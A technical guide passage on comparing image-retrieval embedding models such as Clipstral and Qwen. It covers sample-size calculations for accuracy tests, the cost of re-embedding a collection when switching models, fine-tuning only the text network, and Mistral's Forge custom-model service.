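Suppose that one model would be right on 80.2% of all possible queries and another on 77.5%, as Clipstral and the smaller Qwen model were in Mistral's image retrieval tests. If each model gets its own random sample of queries, the number needed per model to tell them apart at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the gap between them. Here, the part in brackets is 0.159 + 0.174 = 0.333 and d is 0.027, so n is about 1,750.

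Giving both models the same queries takes far fewer. Most queries are easy for both models or too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which is better. Only the queries that exactly one model gets right count. If u is their share of the total,

n = 1.96² × (u − d²) / d²

If exactly one model is right on 10% of queries (u = 10%), the test needs about 520 queries (n). Of the 52 queries that only one model gets right, Clipstral would get about 33 and the Qwen model about 19, a split just uneven enough to be unlikely by chance. If u were 20%, the test would need about 1,050 queries, because the same gap would be harder to detect among more disagreements. A pilot with 100 queries gives a rough estimate of u.

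Both results assume that the measured gap turns out to be exactly 2.7 points. In practice, it will be smaller about half the time, and the test will then miss a real difference. To detect the gap four times out of five, the numbers need to be about twice as large:

| Design | Enough if the measured gap is exactly 2.7 points | Enough to detect the gap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queries, per model | 1,750 | 3,600 |
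| Same queries, u = 10% | 520 | 1,070 |

The larger test on shared queries would take a person at most about three hours to mark, at five seconds per result. Recall@1 requires marking no more than two results per query, so 1,070 queries need up to 2,140 marks.

Many users don't need to detect such a small gap. If switching is only worth the trouble for a model that is at least five points better, about 300 shared queries are enough at the same 10% disagreement rate. It is best to set this threshold before the test, because almost any lead looks important afterwards.

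One model can be better than another even if a test finds no clear winner. Suppose that, out of 500 queries, only the first model is right on 30 and only the second is right on 20. The first model leads by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 4.8, so it could be slightly worse or almost five points better. If even a five-point difference wouldn't matter, the user can pick the cheaper model. Otherwise, they need to test more queries.

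Results for a single language are much less certain than the overall result. With 100 German queries and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Ten versions of one query shouldn't count as ten separate queries, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others.

The winning score among six models probably includes some luck, so it will be a little too high. Comparing the winner with the current system on a new set of queries gives a fairer estimate of the improvement.

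### The cost of switching

Changing models means embedding the entire collection again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. Some databases reject vectors of the wrong length. Intel's *Supported Models* lists three SigLIP 2 models, with vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,152 numbers. Clipstral's vectors also have 1,024 numbers, so a database set up for Clipstral would accept vectors from the second of these models, and the search results would be close to random. Checking the model name and version stored with each vector would reveal the mistake.

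Computing new embeddings may be the smaller part of the work. At the speed Nvidia measured for NV-CLIP on an H100, ten million small pictures would take about 11 hours. People then have to choose new thresholds for duplicates and for photos that fit no class, retrain any small classifiers, and rebuild and retest the index. If the old thresholds came from a few thousand labelled pairs, those labels are still valid and only the scores need recomputing, but an owner who didn't keep the labels has to label pairs again.

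To avoid an interruption, the system can keep the old index running while it fills a new one. Until the switch, new files need a vector from each model, and each query must search the index built with the model that embedded it. Having two indexes temporarily requires about twice the storage. Once the new index is complete and passes the test, all queries can move to it at once. Keeping the old index for a few more weeks makes it possible to switch back quickly if users find problems.

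Customers of Jina AI's earlier text model, v5-text, are an exception. Because jina-embeddings-v5-omni gives text the same vectors as v5-text does, they can add pictures and sound without embedding their documents again. They would still have to re-embed any pictures they had embedded with another model.

If the original pictures are gone, the owner may still be able to convert the old vectors into ones that work with the new model. This involves embedding a few thousand other pictures with both models and training a small network on the resulting pairs of vectors. The converted vectors can't contain detail that the old model lost, so they will probably give worse results than embedding the originals would.

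### Fine-tuning and Forge

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on the user's own examples. For Clipstral, these would be pictures or clips with matching text, such as product photos with the words customers used to find them. Fine-tuning makes sense when the test shows a consistent failure that better queries, cropping or a small classifier can't fix. A museum whose curators use technical names for types of pottery might have this problem.

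A dual encoder can be fine-tuned with less computation by training only the text network. The stored image vectors then remain valid, and the owner has to recompute only the text vectors. Koukounas and colleagues mention NLLB-CLIP, which was trained in a similar way and combines a fixed image network with a multilingual text network. A version with 1.2 billion parameters ranked the right picture in the top five for 82% of captions on the XM3600 multilingual test. Training only the text network suits the museum if the image network already separates the types of pottery and the model just fails to match their names to the images. If two types have nearly the same image vectors, the museum would have to train the image network too and re-embed the whole archive.

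Improving one skill can weaken another. Koukounas and colleagues trained jina-clip-v2 in three stages, the last of which focused on telling relevant texts from similar but irrelevant ones. The table shows recall@5 before and after that stage:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English, text to image | 79.8% | 79.1% |
| English, image to text | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| XM3600, text to image | 84.1% | 81.4% |
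| XM3600, image to text | 84.1% | 83.2% |

English search hardly changed, but multilingual text-to-image search lost 2.7 points, even though the team kept training on captioned images throughout this stage. The team suspects a trade-off between searching text and searching images, but they also raised the image resolution in the same stage, so the cause isn't certain. Testing only in English would have missed most of the loss.

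To catch such damage, the user should choose a set of tests before training begins. One test should measure the skill that needs improving, and the others should cover everything else the model does, including ordinary searches, each language, classification and duplicate removal. The user then runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same items. If only one model is right on 5% of the queries, and each model is right on half of those, 480 queries give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the difference in accuracy, which is enough to rule out a large loss but not a small one.

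As with a small classifier, all photos of the same object must go into either the training data or the test data. If fine-tuning makes the model worse at other tasks, the user can mix general picture-caption pairs into the training data, train for less time, or go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). The user can also keep both models and use the fine-tuned one only for specialist searches, but this requires two sets of picture vectors if fine-tuning changed the vision tower.

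Companies that don't want to do this themselves can pay for Forge, the service for building custom models that Mistral introduced on 17 March 2026. According to eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models*, it ranges from fine-tuning to training a model from scratch on a customer's own mix of data. In *Forge*, Mistral promises evaluation against the customer's own measures instead of generic benchmarks, and a choice of where to run the model. Mistral's *Custom model training* also lists saved versions of the model and alerts when its behaviour drifts.

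These descriptions are mostly about language models, so a customer should ask what Mistral offers for Clipstral in particular and what it costs. The customer should also ask for scores on general tasks, because a model can improve on a measure chosen for one business goal while getting worse at other tasks. The customer should withhold one test set from whoever does the training. The Apache licence lets the customer hire another firm or do the work in-house.
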